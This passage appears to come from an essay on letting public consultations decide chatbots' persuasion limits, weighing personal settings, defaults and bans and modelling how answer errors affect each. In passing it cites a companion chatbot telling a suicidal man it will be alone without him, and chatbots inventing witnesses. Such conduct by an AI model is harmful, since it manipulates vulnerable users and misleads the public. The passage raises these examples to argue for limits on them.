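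The public has had little part in writing constitutions of this kind. Coelho and Hale found only one step towards a participatory version, and it included only US citizens. Larger consultations are possible, since the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, consulted more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. In CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, 55% of respondents trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies that make them. Many respondents would presumably like somebody other than the companies to have a say in the rules.

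### Settings, defaults and bans

People's answers could become limits on persuasion in three main ways. A company could offer *personal settings*, so that each answer limits the chatbot only when it talks to the person who gave it. The public could choose *defaults with personal exceptions*, which apply until a user changes them. Or the public could adopt *fixed bans*, which users could not change.

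Personal settings remove the need to combine people's answers only if everyone answers. Many people never will, so in practice the chatbot always needs a default setting, which the company will choose if the public doesn't.

Participants in the 2023 forum supported both a cautious default and user control. After the discussions, 67.1% of American participants wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default, and 75.2% wanted users to be able to control how predictable a chatbot is. These figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% supported both. Majorities in the other three countries also supported each proposal. But participants didn't want to leave everything to the user. More than 70% in every country wanted companies to train chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance, which would restrict other adults as well as themselves.

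A default needs less public support than a ban. If 55% of people choose a default that the other 45% dislike, the 45% can change it in a minute, whereas a ban would take the option away from them. So it makes sense to let a simple majority set defaults but to require more for a ban, such as a much larger majority or a serious harm that a setting can't prevent. Harm to other people, which was the main argument for public rules, is one example.

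On these grounds, the rule against inventing witnesses could be a fixed ban, because an invented child may affect a public consultation. The ban would keep its exception for specific requests. One-sided argument is better handled by a default, which the user can change. The chatbot would not argue for the driving charge unprompted, but if the user asked for the best case against her own view, it would do so for that conversation.

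It is harder to set a rule for true stories. Majorities in the forum accepted a chatbot that responds to emotion if the user is informed, so the results give no reason to switch true stories off for everyone. But nobody asked about using them to persuade, so the results don't justify switching them on for that purpose. Until somebody asks, a chatbot could offer a story and let the user accept or decline, which is close to the active choice that participants in the 2024 forum preferred for an agent's memory.

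Fixed limits make more sense for children, who cannot be expected to manage exceptions. In CIP's consultations, 73.1% of people supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI, while 54% thought AI companions acceptable for lonely people. The two views are consistent, but a single rule for all ages would have to ignore one.

Answers also differ by country. When the Meta forum asked whether chatbots could use "conversational tactics" to draw out people's deepest thoughts and feelings, if people were notified and the aim was to support them, 71.2% of Brazilians agreed afterwards, compared with 56.2% of Germans. A general wariness of emotion doesn't explain the gap, because Germans had been the most in favor of emotional cues. A company can easily set different defaults in Brazil and Germany, but it would be harder to defend a ban on lying that applied in only one country.

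### When some of the answers are wrong

Wrong answers affect these designs differently. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's users object to emotional appeals and 40% would permit them, but 15% of each group give the wrong answer because they misread the question, click carelessly or are in an odd mood. The assumed 15% falls within the range of inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney experiment.

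Out of 1,000 users, 600 object to appeals and 400 permit them. The chatbot records permission from 90 of those who object (15%) and 340 of those who permit appeals (85%), for a total of 430 users, or 43%. Although 85% of all answers are recorded correctly, 90 of the 430 recorded permissions (21%) come from people who object.

The company could ask twice, on different days and in different words, and use emotional appeals only with people who say yes both times. If the errors are independent, about 14 objectors (0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%) would wrongly say yes twice, and 289 of the 400 people who permit appeals (0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%) would correctly say yes twice. Objectors would then make up only about 4% of the recorded permissions. But the chatbot would withhold appeals from the other 111 people who permit them, or 28%, compared with 60 people under a single question.

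The table adds two defaults, assuming that half of each group never open the settings page and the rest answer one question with the same error rate.

| Rule for 1,000 users | Objectors who get emotional appeals | People who permit appeals but don't get them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone once | 90 | 60 |
| Ask everyone twice and require two yeses | 14 | 111 |
| Off unless the user switches it on | 45 | 230 |
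| On unless the user switches it off | 345 | 30 |
| Banned for everyone | 0 | 400 |

The default matters far more here than the mistakes. If emotional appeals are on unless the user objects, 300 of the 345 people who receive them unwillingly never looked at the settings, so a company should not say that users consented just because they didn't turn the appeals off.

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. If showing an appeal to someone who objects to it is as bad as withholding one from someone who would permit it, asking twice is better, because it produces 125 errors and asking once produces 150. Asking twice remains better as long as an unwanted appeal is at least two-thirds as bad as a missing one. Most people would probably think an unwanted appeal is worse, since someone who misses a story can ask for one.

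A ban needs a much stronger justification. Compared with asking twice, it protects 14 more objectors but denies appeals to 289 more people who would permit them, so it is the better rule only if an unwanted appeal is more than about 21 times as bad as a missing one. That is hard to believe when the appeal is a true story about a child with asthma, but easier to believe when a companion chatbot tells a suicidal man it will be alone without him.

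These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. People who misread a question the first time may read it correctly the second time, but people who think "emotional appeals" means a friendly tone will make the same mistake both times. If half of the 15% are persistent misunderstandings like this, about 49 objectors say yes twice, and they make up 13% of the recorded permissions instead of 4%. A ban would then be the better rule if an unwanted appeal were more than about six times as bad as a missing one. Showing people an example of an emotional appeal before asking would prevent more of these mistakes than asking a third time.

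Random errors matter less in a public vote. In the example, 57% of users would record an objection instead of the true 60%, so objectors would still be the majority. If organisers know that a share *e* of answers is wrong in each direction, they can calculate the true share of objectors as (recorded share − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*), which here is (0.57 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70, or 60%. They can estimate *e* by asking some people twice, because an error rate of 15% would make about a quarter of them contradict themselves. None of this helps an individual user, since the organisers would know how many answers were wrong but not whose.

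Slanted wording is a much greater danger to a public vote. Suppose 60% of voters object, but the phrase "the greatest potential support" in the question leads one in five of them to vote yes, while everyone else records their real view. Recorded objections would fall to 48%, and the majority would change sides. Asking the same question again wouldn't reveal the problem, because people could give the same slanted answer both times. The organisers would have to give different wordings to randomly chosen groups, including one written by opponents of the proposal. If the majority depended on the wording, the result would not justify a ban, and the safest default would be to wait for the user to ask.
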